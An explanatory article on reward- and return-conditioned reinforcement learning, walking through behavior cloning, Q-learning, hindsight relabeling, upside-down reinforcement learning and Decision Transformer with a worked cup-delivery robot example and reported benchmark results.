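# Reward-Conditioned and Return-Conditioned Models: Optimizing by Imitating Scored Behavior

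## What does it mean to optimize by imitating scored behavior?

Return-conditioned and reward-conditioned models learn to act by imitating records of past behavior, each labeled with how well it turned out. After training, a user supplies a high label, and the model produces the kind of behavior that went with high labels in the records. The approach belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning about choosing actions that earn reward, but the model is trained by ordinary supervised learning to predict the recorded action from the recorded circumstances. Researchers have used it on simulated walking robots, real robots that fold laundry, and language models.

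### A robot, a cup and a hundred runs

Suppose a wheeled robot has to bring a cup from a kitchen to a dining table. Its *state* is the situation it is in (here, just its location), an *action* is what it does there, and a *reward* is a number it receives after each action. The robot loses 1 point per minute and gains 10 points on delivery. From the kitchen, it can cross the patio to the table in 5 minutes or enter the hall in 1 minute. From the hall, it can reach the table through the living room in 1 more minute or through the back corridor in 5 more. The same action in the same place always has the same result. Human operators have steered the robot through 100 runs.

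| Route | Runs | Rewards | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patio | 60 | −5 + 10 | 5 |
| Hall, then living room | 20 | −1, then −1 + 10 | 8 |
| Hall, then corridor | 20 | −1, then −5 + 10 | 4 |

A *trajectory* is one recorded run of states, actions and rewards. Its *return* is its total reward, and its *return-to-go* at a given step is the part of that total still to come. A run through the living room has a return of 8, but its return-to-go in the hall is 9, because the minute already lost no longer counts. *Score* is the broadest term and covers any evaluation attached to behavior, including a reward, a return, a human rating, a quality label or a written comment.

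A *policy* is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. The standard goal is to find the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*). The *behavior policy* is the policy, or mixture of policies, that produced the recorded data. Here, it is the operators' habit of choosing the patio 60% of the time and the hall 40%, then splitting evenly between the living room and the corridor.

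The *value* of a state is the average return-to-go from it under some policy. Under the operators' policy, the hall has a value of 7, the average of 9 and 5. Entering the hall from the kitchen therefore gives an average return-to-go of −1 + 7 = 6, while crossing the patio gives 5, so the kitchen has a value of 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 5 = 5.4. The *advantage* of an action is the average return-to-go from taking it minus the value of the state, so it measures how much better the action does than the policy's average action there. Entering the hall has an advantage of +0.6, and crossing the patio has an advantage of −0.4.

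### Copying without looking at the score

The simplest way to get a policy out of the log is *behavior cloning*, supervised learning that copies recorded actions without regard to their score. It adjusts the policy π to make the recorded actions as probable as possible, maximizing

$$\sum_{\tau}\sum_{t}\log \pi(a_t \mid s_t),$$

where τ runs over the trajectories, t over the steps in each, and s and a are the state and action at that step. No reward appears in this expression. If someone swapped the returns of the best and worst routes in the log, the cloned policy would come out identical. On the 100 runs it settles on the operators' own habits and earns their average of 5.4. A variant that always took the most common action would cross the patio every time and earn 5, which is worse.

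*A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the quality of the dataset fully determines how well a cloned policy performs. A policy cloned from mixed data can even perform worse than the data's average quality suggests. In *π0.7*, a paper on Physical Intelligence's robot model, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) warn that naive training on varied demonstrations yields a model that averages different strategies. A cup-carrying robot that averaged "turn left for the patio" with "turn right for the hall" would drive toward the wall between the two doors.

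### Using the rewards in a fixed log

A robot that could practice freely might discover the living-room route by trial and error. But practice can be expensive or unsafe, and often only the log is available. *Offline reinforcement learning* is the problem of finding a good policy from such a fixed dataset, with no chance to try anything new.

The established approach to it is value-based. Jaeger and Geiger (2023), in *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe the idea as predicting the return of each action and then taking the action with the highest prediction. Q-learning, a standard algorithm of this type, stores or computes an estimate Q(s, a) for every state and action. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives its update for a recorded step from state s to state s′ with reward r:

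$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right).$$

Here α sets the size of the correction, and γ is a discount that shrinks later rewards (the cup example uses γ = 1). The update uses the current estimate for the best action in the next state in place of the actual outcome of the rest of the run, which is called *bootstrapping*. Once the estimate for the living room reaches 9, the estimate for entering the hall moves toward −1 + 9 = 8, even though the operators who entered the hall averaged only 6. The robot then goes through the hall and the living room, and earns 8.

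This works perfectly with two decisions and a complete log. It is fragile with neural networks and realistic data, because every estimate depends on other estimates and the maximization tends to pick actions that the network overrates. In an offline problem, the robot cannot discover the error by trying the action. Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019), in *Reward-Conditioned Policies*, gave instability and sensitivity to settings as reasons for seeking a supervised alternative. Zhou and Levine (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Guidance*, still start from the same trade-off, in which supervised training is stable and scales well but is limited by the quality of the demonstrations.

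### Label, imitate, request

The alternative keeps the supervised training of behavior cloning and adds one input. It first labels every recorded step with a score, such as the return of its run, then trains a policy to predict the recorded action from the state and the label. At run time, someone sets the label to a high value and lets the policy act.

When the label is the return, this is *return conditioning*. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, write its training loss as

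$$\hat{L}(\pi) = -\sum_{\tau}\sum_{t}\log \pi(a_t \mid s_t, g(\tau)),$$

where g(τ) is the return of trajectory τ. Minimizing this is behavior cloning with g(τ) as an extra input. It involves no bootstrapping and no search for a best action. Decision Transformer, a widely cited model from 2021, fits the same form, with the history of the run included in the state.

In the cup example, all 20 runs labeled 8 went from the kitchen into the hall. A policy fitted to the log therefore enters the hall when given the label 8 in the kitchen. If the labels are returns-to-go, the requested number then rises to 9, because the robot has just lost 1 point and needs 9 more to total 8. Every recorded run with 9 to go went through the living room, so the robot does too, and it earns 8 without having compared two routes.

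The label doesn't have to be a return. *Success conditioning* uses a yes-or-no outcome, and other versions use the advantage or a person's rating. Ai and colleagues put three labels into their robot model's text prompt: the episode's length, a quality grade from 1 to 5, and whether the robot made a mistake in that segment. People supplied the grades and mistake labels. At run time, the prompt always contains quality 5 and no mistake, with a speed near the fast end of the task's data.

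### Three ways for a score to enter a supervised loss

*RvS* (Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2021) groups together methods that turn reinforcement learning into conditional, filtered or weighted imitation. All three kinds train on recorded actions, but they differ in how they use the score.

*Filtered imitation* drops the low-scored data and clones the rest. Keeping the best fifth of the cup log leaves 20 runs through the living room, and the cloned policy earns 8. This crude method is hard to beat. On simulated walking and running tasks, where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100, Emmons and colleagues found that plain cloning averaged 39.6, cloning the top 10% of trajectories averaged 56.2, and conditioning on reward averaged 54.7. But filtering can also discard too much. On a small set of human demonstrations of kitchen tasks, in which every run completed all the tasks,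 keeping only the top 10% cut the score from 65.0 to 4.0. Conditioning on reward scored 1.5 there, while conditioning on the desired end state scored 50.2. *Ambient Diffusion Policy* (2026) calls filtering wasteful, and cites a robot system that improved by discarding 80% of its demonstrations.

Weighting keeps every example but multiplies its loss by a number that grows with the score, commonly an exponential. If the weight doubles with each extra point of return, the 20 best runs carry about 70% of the total weight instead of 20%, and the resulting policy averages a return of about 7.0. A steeper weighting would push the average closer to 8, but it would be close to filtering because the bad runs would have almost no influence.

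Conditioning gives the score to the model as an input and leaves all examples at equal weight. Kumar and colleagues show how it relates to weighting. They look for a distribution over trajectories τ and returns Z that raises the expected return while staying close to the distribution p in the data. The solution is proportional to

$$p(\tau, Z)\,\exp(Z/\beta),$$

where a smaller β means a stronger push toward high returns. One can imitate this directly by using exp(Z/β) as a weight. Or one can split p(τ, Z) into p(τ | Z), which describes what runs with a given return look like, and p(Z), which describes how often each return occurs. The exponential depends only on Z, so it changes how often each return should occur and leaves p(τ | Z) alone. Plain, unweighted imitation can learn p(τ | Z), and the preference for high returns enters afterwards, through the choice of request.

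This is why bad data stays useful. As Kumar and colleagues put it, actions that led to a mediocre return are optimal supervision for a mediocre policy. A patio run is a correct example of how to deliver a cup for 5 points, even though it is a poor example of how to deliver one well. It also includes skills that the fast route needs, such as gripping the cup, keeping it level and stopping at the table.

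The benefit depends on the model sharing what it learns across labels. If the policy were a lookup table with a separate entry for each combination of state and label, the entries for 8 would depend only on the 20 runs that returned 8, and conditioning would give the same policy as filtering. A neural network uses the same weights for every label, so training on low-scoring runs can improve its behavior when it is conditioned on a high score.

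The practical benefit of this is less certain than the argument implies. In the most favorable test, Ai and colleagues graded human demonstrations of laundry folding by quality and speed. They then trained eight models from scratch on the top 30%, 50%, 80% and all of the data, with and without the labels. Performance kept rising as worse data was added when the models had labels, but could fall when they didn't. This comes close to demonstrating the claim directly, though only on one task and with the company's own model.

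Yan, Gong and colleagues (2026) ran a broader comparison in *What Matters in Quality-Aware VLA Pretraining* and found that no single method was best on all three models they tested. They applied filtering, weighting and conditioning to each model using the same 5,000 robot demonstrations, then fine-tuned it on 24 target tasks. The most consistent form of conditioning on a whole-episode grade raised success over plain cloning from 57.4% to 58.0% in one model, from 5.1% to 8.8% in another and from 25.8% to 27.8% in the third. In the third model, filtering beat conditioning in all four matched settings. When the researchers repeated the comparison with three training runs per model, conditioning beat plain cloning in six of nine cases, tied in one and lost in two. Yan and colleagues leave open whether conditioning's gains come from keeping all the data.

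### Where could the improvement come from?

Although its teachers averaged 5.4, the cup robot earns 8 by imitation because 20 of the runs already earned 8 and the label identifies them. Emmons and colleagues found a similar pattern in a simulated walker trained on data from one mediocre policy and one expert. Whatever return they requested, the walker performed at roughly one of those two levels. Requesting 100 produced about 70, and requesting 110 produced about 105.

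Picking out good runs may not be enough. No run in the cup log earned 9, so the network has no example to imitate when asked for 9 in the kitchen. In a less predictable house, a run might score well through luck rather than good choices. The network may also barely use the label, as Zhou and Levine found for policies conditioned on advantage. *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues, 2022) showed that labeling experience with its outcome and imitating it does not necessarily improve the policy. Since the network is trained only to imitate but is asked for better than typical behavior, we need to explain where any improvement comes from and what limits it.

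## How can a failed attempt serve as a correct demonstration?

Suppose someone sends the cup-carrying robot to the dining table, but it goes through the hall and the study and stops on the balcony. The run is useless as an example of reaching the table, but a robot that needs to reach the balcony could copy it move for move. *Hindsight relabeling* treats the outcome a run reached as though it had been the goal. Return conditioning does the same with a number, the return the run earned.

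### Learning about every goal from one step

Kaelbling (1993), in *Learning to Achieve Goals*, studied agents whose goal keeps changing, like a delivery robot that gets a new destination after each trip. Kaelbling's algorithm, DG-learning, is a relative of Q-learning that estimates distances instead of rewards. DG(s, a, g) is the expected number of steps from state s to goal g if the agent starts with action a and acts optimally afterwards. After a step from s to s′, the algorithm updates its estimate:

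$$DG(s,a,g) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,DG(s,a,g) + \alpha\left(1 + \min_{a'} DG(s',a',g)\right).$$

For any goal g, including one the agent wasn't pursuing, the distance from the current state is one step plus the distance from the next state. When the robot moves from the kitchen to the hall on its way to the table, the same move can correct its estimates for reaching the study and the balcony. Kaelbling called this "all-goals updating" in a companion paper, *Hierarchical Learning in Stochastic Domains*. It doesn't speed up learning for the current goal, and the computation it requires grows with the number of states. But with it, DG-learning learned to reach changing goals with about a tenth of the data that ordinary Q-learning needed.

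The trick is sound because Q-learning is *off-policy*, meaning it can learn about one policy from data that another policy produced. *Many-Goals Reinforcement Learning* (2018) states that the estimates for all goals converge to their optimal values if they are stored in a lookup table, the learning rates are suitable, and the agent keeps trying every action in every state.

### Hindsight Experience Replay

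*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) brought the idea to neural networks. It addresses *sparse* reward, where the agent learns only whether it has succeeded. The paper gives the example of a hockey player whose shot passes to the right of the net. A standard algorithm learns little from the miss, although the same shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right.

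Their simplest test is a row of n bits. Each action flips one bit, and the agent has n moves to turn a random starting row into a random target row. It receives −1 for every step on which the row doesn't match. There are 8,192 possible rows with 13 bits but about 10¹⁵ with 50, so at that length an agent that starts out flipping bits at random will practically never see any reward except −1. A deep Q-network (Q-learning with a neural network in place of the table) solved the task only up to 13 bits, but solved it up to 50 with hindsight relabeling.

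The method stores every episode twice, once with its original target and once with the target replaced by the row where the episode ended. It then recomputes the rewards, so the final move of the second copy counts as a success. At least half of the stored episodes therefore contain a reward other than −1. Because the network receives the target as an input, what it learns about rows it has reached can carry over to rows it hasn't.

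This is still value-based learning. Relabeling changes the goal and the reward in the record, and the usual Q-learning update is then used to find the best action, which may not be the recorded one. If the robot circled the study twice before finding the balcony, Q-learning could still produce a direct route from the individual steps.

Andrychowicz and colleagues also tested the method on a simulated robot arm that had to push a box, slide a puck to a spot beyond its reach, or pick up a box and hold it in the air. The underlying algorithm solved all three tasks almost perfectly with relabeling and none without it. The best version relabeled each step with four or eight positions that the object reached later in the same episode. Rewards that measured the distance to the target failed with and without relabeling, although one might expect them to be easier to learn from. In some runs the arm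 learned not to touch the box, perhaps because clumsy pushes lowered its reward. On a physical robot, the pick-and-place policy succeeded in 2 of 5 trials, and in 5 of 5 after retraining with noise added to its observations.

### Copying the relabeled run

Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning*, removed the value function. Their method, goal-conditioned supervised learning, relabels a run and then simply imitates it. For each recorded state, it takes a state that the run reached h steps later, calls that the goal, and trains the policy to predict the recorded action from the current state, the goal and h. The robot's failed trip to the table supplies six examples:

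| State | Goal label | Steps to get there | Action to imitate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | Hall | 1 | Enter the hall |
| Kitchen | Study | 2 | Enter the hall |
| Kitchen | Balcony | 3 | Enter the hall |
| Hall | Study | 1 | Turn into the study |
| Hall | Balcony | 2 | Turn into the study |
| Study | Balcony | 1 | Go out to the balcony |

None of them has the table as its goal. A run with T states yields T(T − 1)/2 examples, so each 50-step run in the paper's experiments yields more than 1,200.

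Since the policy copies these actions without checking them against alternatives, they have to be correct as they stand. Whether they are depends on what counts as success. Ghosh and colleagues ask only that the agent be at the goal when time runs out:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{g}\left[P_{\pi}(s_T = g)\right].$$

A robot that circles the study and reaches the balcony after ten steps has correctly demonstrated how to be on the balcony after ten steps, even though it took a poor route. If the objective were to find the shortest route, much of the relabeled data would be wrong. In practice the learned routes were still fairly direct, which Ghosh and colleagues attribute to one network having to handle all time limits. The demonstrations also depend on actions having predictable results. If a gust of wind blew the robot onto the balcony, copying its actions on a calm day wouldn't get it there.

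The full algorithm is a loop. It picks a goal, runs the current policy toward it, relabels the run with the states it reached, adds the examples to everything collected so far, and trains again. Ghosh and colleagues proved that imitation in this loop raises a lower bound on the true objective:

$$J(\pi) \ge J_{\text{GCSL}}(\pi) - 4T(T-1)\alpha^2 + C.$$

J_GCSL is the log-probability that the policy assigns to the relabeled actions, C is a constant, and α is the largest difference between the new policy's action probabilities and those of the policy that collected the data. The penalty grows quickly, reaching 98 for a difference of 0.1 over 50 steps, even though the bounded quantity lies between 0 and 1. So the bound is most informative when the policy changes little between rounds of fresh data. The objective can also fall while its lower bound rises, so the result does not rule out the failures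 that Eysenbach and colleagues later found.

A separate theorem shows that, for fixed data, the policy that best imitates the relabeled data is also optimal for reaching goals if two conditions hold. An action taken in a given state must always have the same result, and the data-collecting policy must have some chance of taking every action in every state. Both conditions are demanding, and the second is hard to meet with an ordinary log.

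On five simulated tasks, the method mostly matched or beat a value-based learner with hindsight relabeling and PPO, a standard algorithm that adjusts the policy directly to earn more reward. It won by a wide margin at pushing objects and at manipulating them with a robotic hand, and lost slightly to PPO at opening a door. Its performance also varied less across nine network and training settings than the value-based learner's did. But when Ghosh and colleagues collected all the data with a fixed policy, learning was much slower. Relabeling makes every run a correct example of something, but the agent has to keep collecting data as its policy improves to get runs that end near the goals people care about. Even then, it finds new places mostly through randomness in its actions, which the paper gives as the method's main limitation.

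### Turning the return into a command

The outcome can also be a reward instead of a place. *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* (Schmidhuber, 2019) proposed labeling a stretch of behavior with the reward it collected and the time it took. In *upside-down reinforcement learning*, the model takes the return as an input and predicts the action, whereas a value function takes the action as an input and predicts the return. The user can issue a command such as "get this much return in this many steps". A single run of 1,000 steps contains about half a million stretches, and each is an example of a command the agent happened to carry out.

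Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019), in *Training Agents Using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, built a working version. They call the model a *behavior function*, and in a small enough world it needs no neural network, because one can answer a command by counting:

$$B(a \mid s, d^r, d^h) = \frac{N_a(s, d^r, d^h)}{N(s, d^r, d^h)}.$$

N is the number of recorded stretches that start in state s, last d^h steps and collect a return of d^r. N_a is the number of those that begin with action a.

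If each choice of route in the 100-run cup log counts as one step, a run through the corridor yields three examples. In the kitchen, "−1 in one step" and "4 in two steps" are both paired with entering the hall. In the hall, "5 in one step" is paired with taking the corridor. When the robot is in the kitchen and is asked for 5 in one step, it crosses the patio, because all 60 matching stretches did. A request for 8 in two steps sends it into the hall, as before. No stretches match a request for 8 in one step, so the count gives zero divided by zero. A neural network trained on the same examples would still produce an answer, and the method relies on such answers being sensible.

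The algorithm of Srivastava and colleagues repeats five steps, apart from the random runs at the start:

1. Run a few episodes with random actions and put them in a *replay buffer*, a store of past runs that keeps only a fixed number of the best.
2. Pick stored runs and moments in them at random. Train the network to predict the recorded action from the state, the return-to-go and the number of steps left.
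3. Take the highest-scoring runs in the buffer and compute the mean M and standard deviation S of their returns. Set the command's time limit to the average length of those runs, and draw its return at random between M and M + S.
4. Let the network act on the command. After every step, subtract the reward it just received from the return still wanted, and subtract 1 from the time left.
5. Add the new runs to the buffer, labeled with what they earned and not with what the command asked for. Go back to training.

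Suppose the best four runs in the buffer returned 5, 8, 8 and 8. Their mean is 7.25 and their standard deviation is about 1.3, so the next commands specify returns between 7.25 and 8.55, some of them higher than any run has earned. The network may do no better than before, but because it samples its actions at random, a run occasionally does better. That run enters the buffer and raises the returns specified in the next round of commands.

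The supervised update in step 2 doesn't favor high returns. The algorithm moves toward them by discarding weak runs, by commanding slightly higher returns each time, and through lucky samples. It therefore combines conditioning with filtered imitation, so its results don't show what conditioning alone would achieve. Srivastava and colleagues warn that in highly random environments, a relabeled run shows only that a command can be fulfilled, not necessarily the best way to fulfill it. In such environments the loop can even diverge.

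### What the first experiments found

Srivastava and colleagues tuned every method on each of four simulated tasks, then did 20 training runs per method. The comparison methods were well-known value-based and policy-gradient algorithms, though not the strongest of the time.

| Task | Result for upside-down reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| Landing a spacecraft | Solved the task about as well as a deep Q-network, but behind the best comparison method |
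| Dodging fireballs, from images | Clearly ahead of both comparison methods |
| Swimming with a three-link robot | Ahead of two comparison methods and level with the third |
| Balancing a double pendulum | Much slower than the others, and some runs never solved it |

They then withheld all rewards until the last step of each episode, so the lander received its total only after landing or crashing. The comparison methods became unstable or very slow, or failed completely. Upside-down reinforcement learning kept much of its performance and improved on the double pendulum. Q-learning has to pass a late reward backward through a chain of estimates, whereas a return label applies directly to every step of the run, and delaying the rewards doesn't change the total.

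This is the best result in the paper, but the comparison isn't entirely even. Srivastava and colleagues retuned all methods for delayed rewards on the lander, while on the other tasks they kept the settings chosen for ordinary rewards, which may have hurt the methods that are more sensitive to settings. One comparison method did perform well on the lander, though only with a few of the settings they tried.

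Another experiment tested whether a trained agent produces the return it is asked for or always aims for the highest return it can get. For one lander agent, the correlation between requested and achieved returns was about 0.98. This is surprising because training had long since shifted to high-scoring runs. Some other agents couldn't produce very low returns on request.

When Srivastava and colleagues appended the command to the state, results varied a lot between runs. Early in training, when the data isn't very diverse, a network can reduce its error while giving the command almost no weight. The researchers got reliable results from designs in which the command multiplies the network's internal signals, which makes it hard to ignore.

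### Returns or advantages as the label

Kumar and colleagues developed reward-conditioned policies at about the same time and also found that multiplying the label in worked better than appending it. Their loop is similar, but the buffer drops the oldest data instead of the worst, and they draw requests from a bell curve whose center moves up as better results arrive. They compared two labels, the return-to-go and the advantage.

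The advantage is the return-to-go minus an estimate of the state's value. In the cup log, the kitchen has a value of 5.4 and the hall 7. A run through the living room therefore gets the label 8 − 5.4 = +2.6 in the kitchen and 9 − 7 = +2 in the hall. A run through the corridor gets −1.4 and −2, and crossing the patio gets −0.4. A request for about +2 makes sense in either place, because it means a run that goes better than usual from there.

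A fixed return doesn't have this property. Kumar and colleagues labeled each step with its return-to-go but kept the requested return the same throughout the run when the policy acted, a mismatch that Srivastava and colleagues pointed out. A robot conditioned on a return of 8 in the kitchen would still be conditioned on 8 in the hall, where every recorded label is 9 or 5. This may partly explain why conditioning on advantage did substantially better than conditioning on return on all the benchmark tasks.

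On the lander, the advantage version scored 238. Kumar and colleagues cite about 150 for the first version of upside-down reinforcement learning, but the later version of that work averaged above 200, and Srivastava and colleagues caution against comparing scores across different code and test procedures. The advantage version did about as well as PPO or better, but trailed the best reinforcement learning algorithms.

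Kumar and colleagues also trained on fixed data from a mediocre policy, so no better runs were added during training. The advantage version beat the average of its data in both environments they tried. The return version performed about the same as behavior cloning, so asking for a high return added little or nothing in this test. Both versions improved substantially when high-scoring examples were given more weight in training. Most of the early evidence for return labels thus comes from settings where something else also selected for good behavior. The advantage label has its own drawback. It needs a value function, which Kumar and colleagues trained partly by bootstrapping, and this brings back some of what the approach was meant to avoid.

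### What current work has kept

The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* teaches goal and reward conditioning as ways to learn from a dataset of demonstrations that are imperfect or come from a different task. These methods have also done best on fixed data. Ashley, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Learning Relative Return Policies With Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* that the methods still struggled to compete when the agent had to gather its own experience. They suspect that constantly asking for higher returns fills the buffer with high-return examples, so the network forgets how to follow other commands.

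Their own experiments tested a command that Schmidhuber had suggested, "get more than this return". This command allows much more relabeling, because a run with a return of 8 is a correct example of getting more than 7, more than 5 and so on. In a toy problem with six levers that gave 1 to 6 points, the command made the agent favor the lever that gave 6. When the task was to balance a pole on a cart, the agent usually got only slightly more than the stated return. Both results satisfy the command, but only the first is what someone seeking the highest return would want.

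*Upside Down Reinforcement Learning with Policy Generators* (Di Ventura, Ashley and colleagues, 2025) keeps the full loop but changes what the model produces. Its network takes a requested return and outputs all the weights of a second network, which then acts. On a simulated hopping robot it matched a more complex method that also trains a separate evaluator, with both averaging a return of about 2,070. On a swimming robot it reached 300 against the other method's 320, and its final results varied more between runs. Di Ventura and colleagues note that imitation carries a risk here too. If two very different policies earn the same return, the network may learn their average, which might not earn that return. They rarely saw this happen.

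The newest uses of relabeling involve goals in ordinary language, which makes the labels uncertain. In the bit-flipping puzzle, the new label is always correct because the program can read the row of bits at the end of the episode. When a robot is told to put a sponge in the sink and fails, there is no such record of which instruction it did carry out. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a model that processes images and text to infer that instruction from the robot's behavior during training. The model makes a constrained judgment about the run instead of describing it freely.

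The same difficulty arises with language-model agents, which carry out tasks by calling software tools and reading the results. *Improving Language Agents through BREW* (2025) relabels failed runs with new tasks and has the agent attempt those tasks, which raised the share of passing runs in its data from half to about two thirds. Task success improved on all the benchmarks tested. But the relabeled runs went into a written knowledge base that the agent consults, and the model was not trained to imitate them.

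*AgentHER* (2026) stays closer to the 2019 recipe and pairs the recorded behavior from failed runs with new goals to make training data. It accepts a new goal only if the agent's observations support every factual claim in it and two language models each judge with sufficient confidence that the run achieves it. Otherwise it discards the run. These checks are less reliable than those in the bit-flipping puzzle, where the program could read the final state directly. If both models wrongly judge that an agent booked a flight, the training data will include its failed attempt as a demonstration of how to book one.

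## How does Decision Transformer work, and what did its experiments show?

In upside-down reinforcement learning, the agent keeps gathering new runs and discarding the worst ones, so its results don't show how much the conditioning contributes. In *Decision Transformer* (2021), Chen, Lu and colleagues removed that loop by training their model once on a fixed log of runs, without gathering new ones. The model is a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, so it can use the recent history of a run as well as the current state.

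### A run written as a sequence

A transformer processes a sequence of items called *tokens*. In a language model, these are words or pieces of words, and the model predicts each one from those before it. Chen and colleagues write a run with three tokens per step:

$$\tau = (\hat{R}_1, s_1, a_1, \hat{R}_2, s_2, a_2, \ldots, \hat{R}_T, s_T, a_T),$$

where R̂ is the return-to-go, s the state and a the action. They use the return-to-go instead of the reward because the action should depend on what the run has yet to earn.

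To get a run of three steps from the cup example, count putting the cup on the table as a separate action that earns the 10 points. A trip through the living room then becomes:

*8, kitchen, enter the hall, 9, hall, cross the living room, 10, table, put down the cup.*

A trip through the corridor starts with *4, kitchen, enter the hall, 5, hall, take the corridor*.

Separate learned layers convert each return, state and action token into a vector of 128 numbers. Images first go through a network suited to pictures. The model then adds the same vector to all three tokens of a step to encode that step's position in the run. It receives only the last K steps, or 3K tokens. K was 20 for most of the simulated robots and 30 or 50 for video games.

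Inside the transformer, a mechanism called *attention* lets each token draw on the others. From token i the network computes a query q, a key k and a value v, and the output for that token is

$$z_i = \sum_{j \le i} \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j)}{\sum_{l \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_l)}\, v_j.$$

The fraction is the weight that token i gives to token j, and it is large when token i's query matches token j's key. The limit j ≤ i is the *causal mask*, which blocks information from later tokens. When the model predicts the action in the hall, it can use the fact that the robot came from the kitchen, but not that the robot ended up in the living room. The return-to-go is the only information about the future that the model is deliberately given, since it is the total reward from the rest of the run.

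### A loss on the actions alone

At each state token, the model predicts the action that comes next, and training compares the prediction with the recorded action. For continuous actions, such as the forces on a robot's joints, the loss over K steps is

$$L = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{t}\lVert a_t - \hat{a}_t\rVert^2,$$

where â is the predicted action. For a choice among a few buttons, the loss is the negative log-probability of the recorded button, as in the general formula for return conditioning.

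The loss has no term for predicting states or returns. Chen and colleagues tried predicting those too and found no improvement. The loss also does not favor high returns. The model learns from the corridor runs to take the corridor when the token before "hall" is 5, and from the living-room runs to cross the living room when that token is 9.

Training with squared error averages different strategies, as it does in behavior cloning, because the prediction that minimizes the error is the average of the actions recorded in the same context. Adding the return and the history to the context makes conflicting actions rarer but doesn't rule them out.

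### Acting on a request

To use the trained model, someone chooses a target return and places it before the starting state. The model predicts an action, the robot carries it out, and the program subtracts the reward from the target. It then appends the new target and the new state to the sequence, and the cycle repeats until the run ends. With a target of 8, the cup robot goes through three rounds:

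| Step | Return requested | State | Predicted action | Reward | Next request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | Kitchen | Enter the hall | −1 | 8 − (−1) = 9 |
| 2 | 9 | Hall | Cross the living room | −1 | 9 − (−1) = 10 |
| 3 | 10 | Table | Put down the cup | +10 | 10 − 10 = 0 |

The subtraction keeps the request in line with the labels in the log, unlike the fixed request that Kumar and colleagues used.

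Subtracting the reward can also push the request out of the recorded range. Suppose the robot takes the corridor by mistake in step 2 and loses 5 points. The next request is 9 − (−5) = 14, although every recorded run had 10 points left to earn at the table. Requests beyond the recorded returns need separate treatment, as do worlds where luck affects the outcome. *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) addresses the role of luck.

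Choosing the first target also takes knowledge that may not be in the log. For the simulated robots, Chen and colleagues mostly requested an expert's return, but requested half of that for one robot with weaker data. For the video games, they requested either about the best return in the data or about five times that. Emmons and colleagues later tuned the target separately for each task, and described choosing a target without test runs as an important open problem.

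### Atari games from 1% of the data

The first experiments used four Atari games. The data came from the 50 million steps that a deep Q-network had stored in its replay buffer while learning to play. Chen and colleagues kept 500,000 of those steps (1%) and trained each model three times. They scaled the scores so that a random player gets 0 and a professional gamer gets 100.

The experiments mainly compared Decision Transformer with Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), a leading value-based method for fixed data. CQL deliberately keeps its value estimates low to avoid choosing actions whose value the network overestimates. Chen and colleagues conjecture that Decision Transformer doesn't need this correction because it never optimizes against a learned estimate.

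The table includes three variants that help explain the results. The first is the same transformer without the return tokens, which makes it behavior cloning with a history. The second keeps the returns but receives only the current step. The third clones the best-scoring 10% of the data.

| Game | Decision Transformer | Without returns | Without history | Best 10% only | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
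| Breakout | 267.5 | 138.9 | 73.9 | 28.5 | 211.1 |
| Qbert | 15.4 | 17.3 | 13.6 | 6.6 | 104.2 |
| Pong | 106.1 | 85.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 111.9 |
| Seaquest | 2.5 | 2.1 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.7 |

Chen and colleagues describe Decision Transformer as competitive with CQL on three of the four games. Its most impressive result is its lead on Breakout, but the standard deviation across the three training runs was 97.5, larger than the lead. On Seaquest, both methods were barely better than random. On Qbert, CQL matched the professional's score, while Decision Transformer got 15% of the way from random play to that score. CQL's average over the four games is slightly higher, at 107 against 98.

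Adding returns to the model's input nearly doubled the Breakout score and raised Pong from 85 to 106, so the returns helped on those games beyond what imitation alone achieved. They made no clear difference on the other two games. Removing the history lowered scores more than removing the returns did on all four games, and on Pong it eliminated nearly all of the performance. Much of Decision Transformer's performance on Atari therefore came from imitation that used the history, and only part of it came from conditioning on a high return.

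It isn't obvious why the history matters so much, since each state already contained several recent frames. Chen and colleagues suggest that past actions help the model identify which of the many policies in the data it is imitating. A replay buffer mixes beginner play with much better play, and a few seconds of a run could reveal which kind of player produced it.

### Simulated robots

The second set of experiments used D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets. The tasks are to move a simulated half-cheetah, one-legged hopper or two-legged walker forward, and each task has three datasets. "Medium" contains a million steps from a policy that scores about a third as high as an expert. "Medium-replay" contains all the steps recorded while an agent was learning to reach that level. "Medium-expert" combines a million medium steps with a million from an expert.

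On a scale where an expert scores 100, Decision Transformer averaged 74.7 over these nine datasets, compared with 63.9 for CQL, a value-based method, and 46.4 for plain cloning. However, the CQL scores came from an earlier publication, which Emmons and colleagues note used an older version of the datasets, so the scores are no longer comparable. When they retrained CQL on the corrected version, it averaged 80.6 on the same nine datasets, ahead of Decision Transformer.

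The large improvement over plain cloning still holds. A model trained only to imitate performed much better on mixed data when it was conditioned on return. This leaves the question of whether a simple filter could do as well.

### Does it do more than copy the good runs?

Chen and colleagues tested this by cloning only the best 10%, 25% or 40% of the data. They used the medium and medium-replay datasets and added a task in which a simulated arm reaches for a target. Cloning the best 10% averaged 56.7 and scored higher than Decision Transformer on five of the eight datasets. They report an average of 56.1 for Decision Transformer, but the eight scores they list for it average 54.9.

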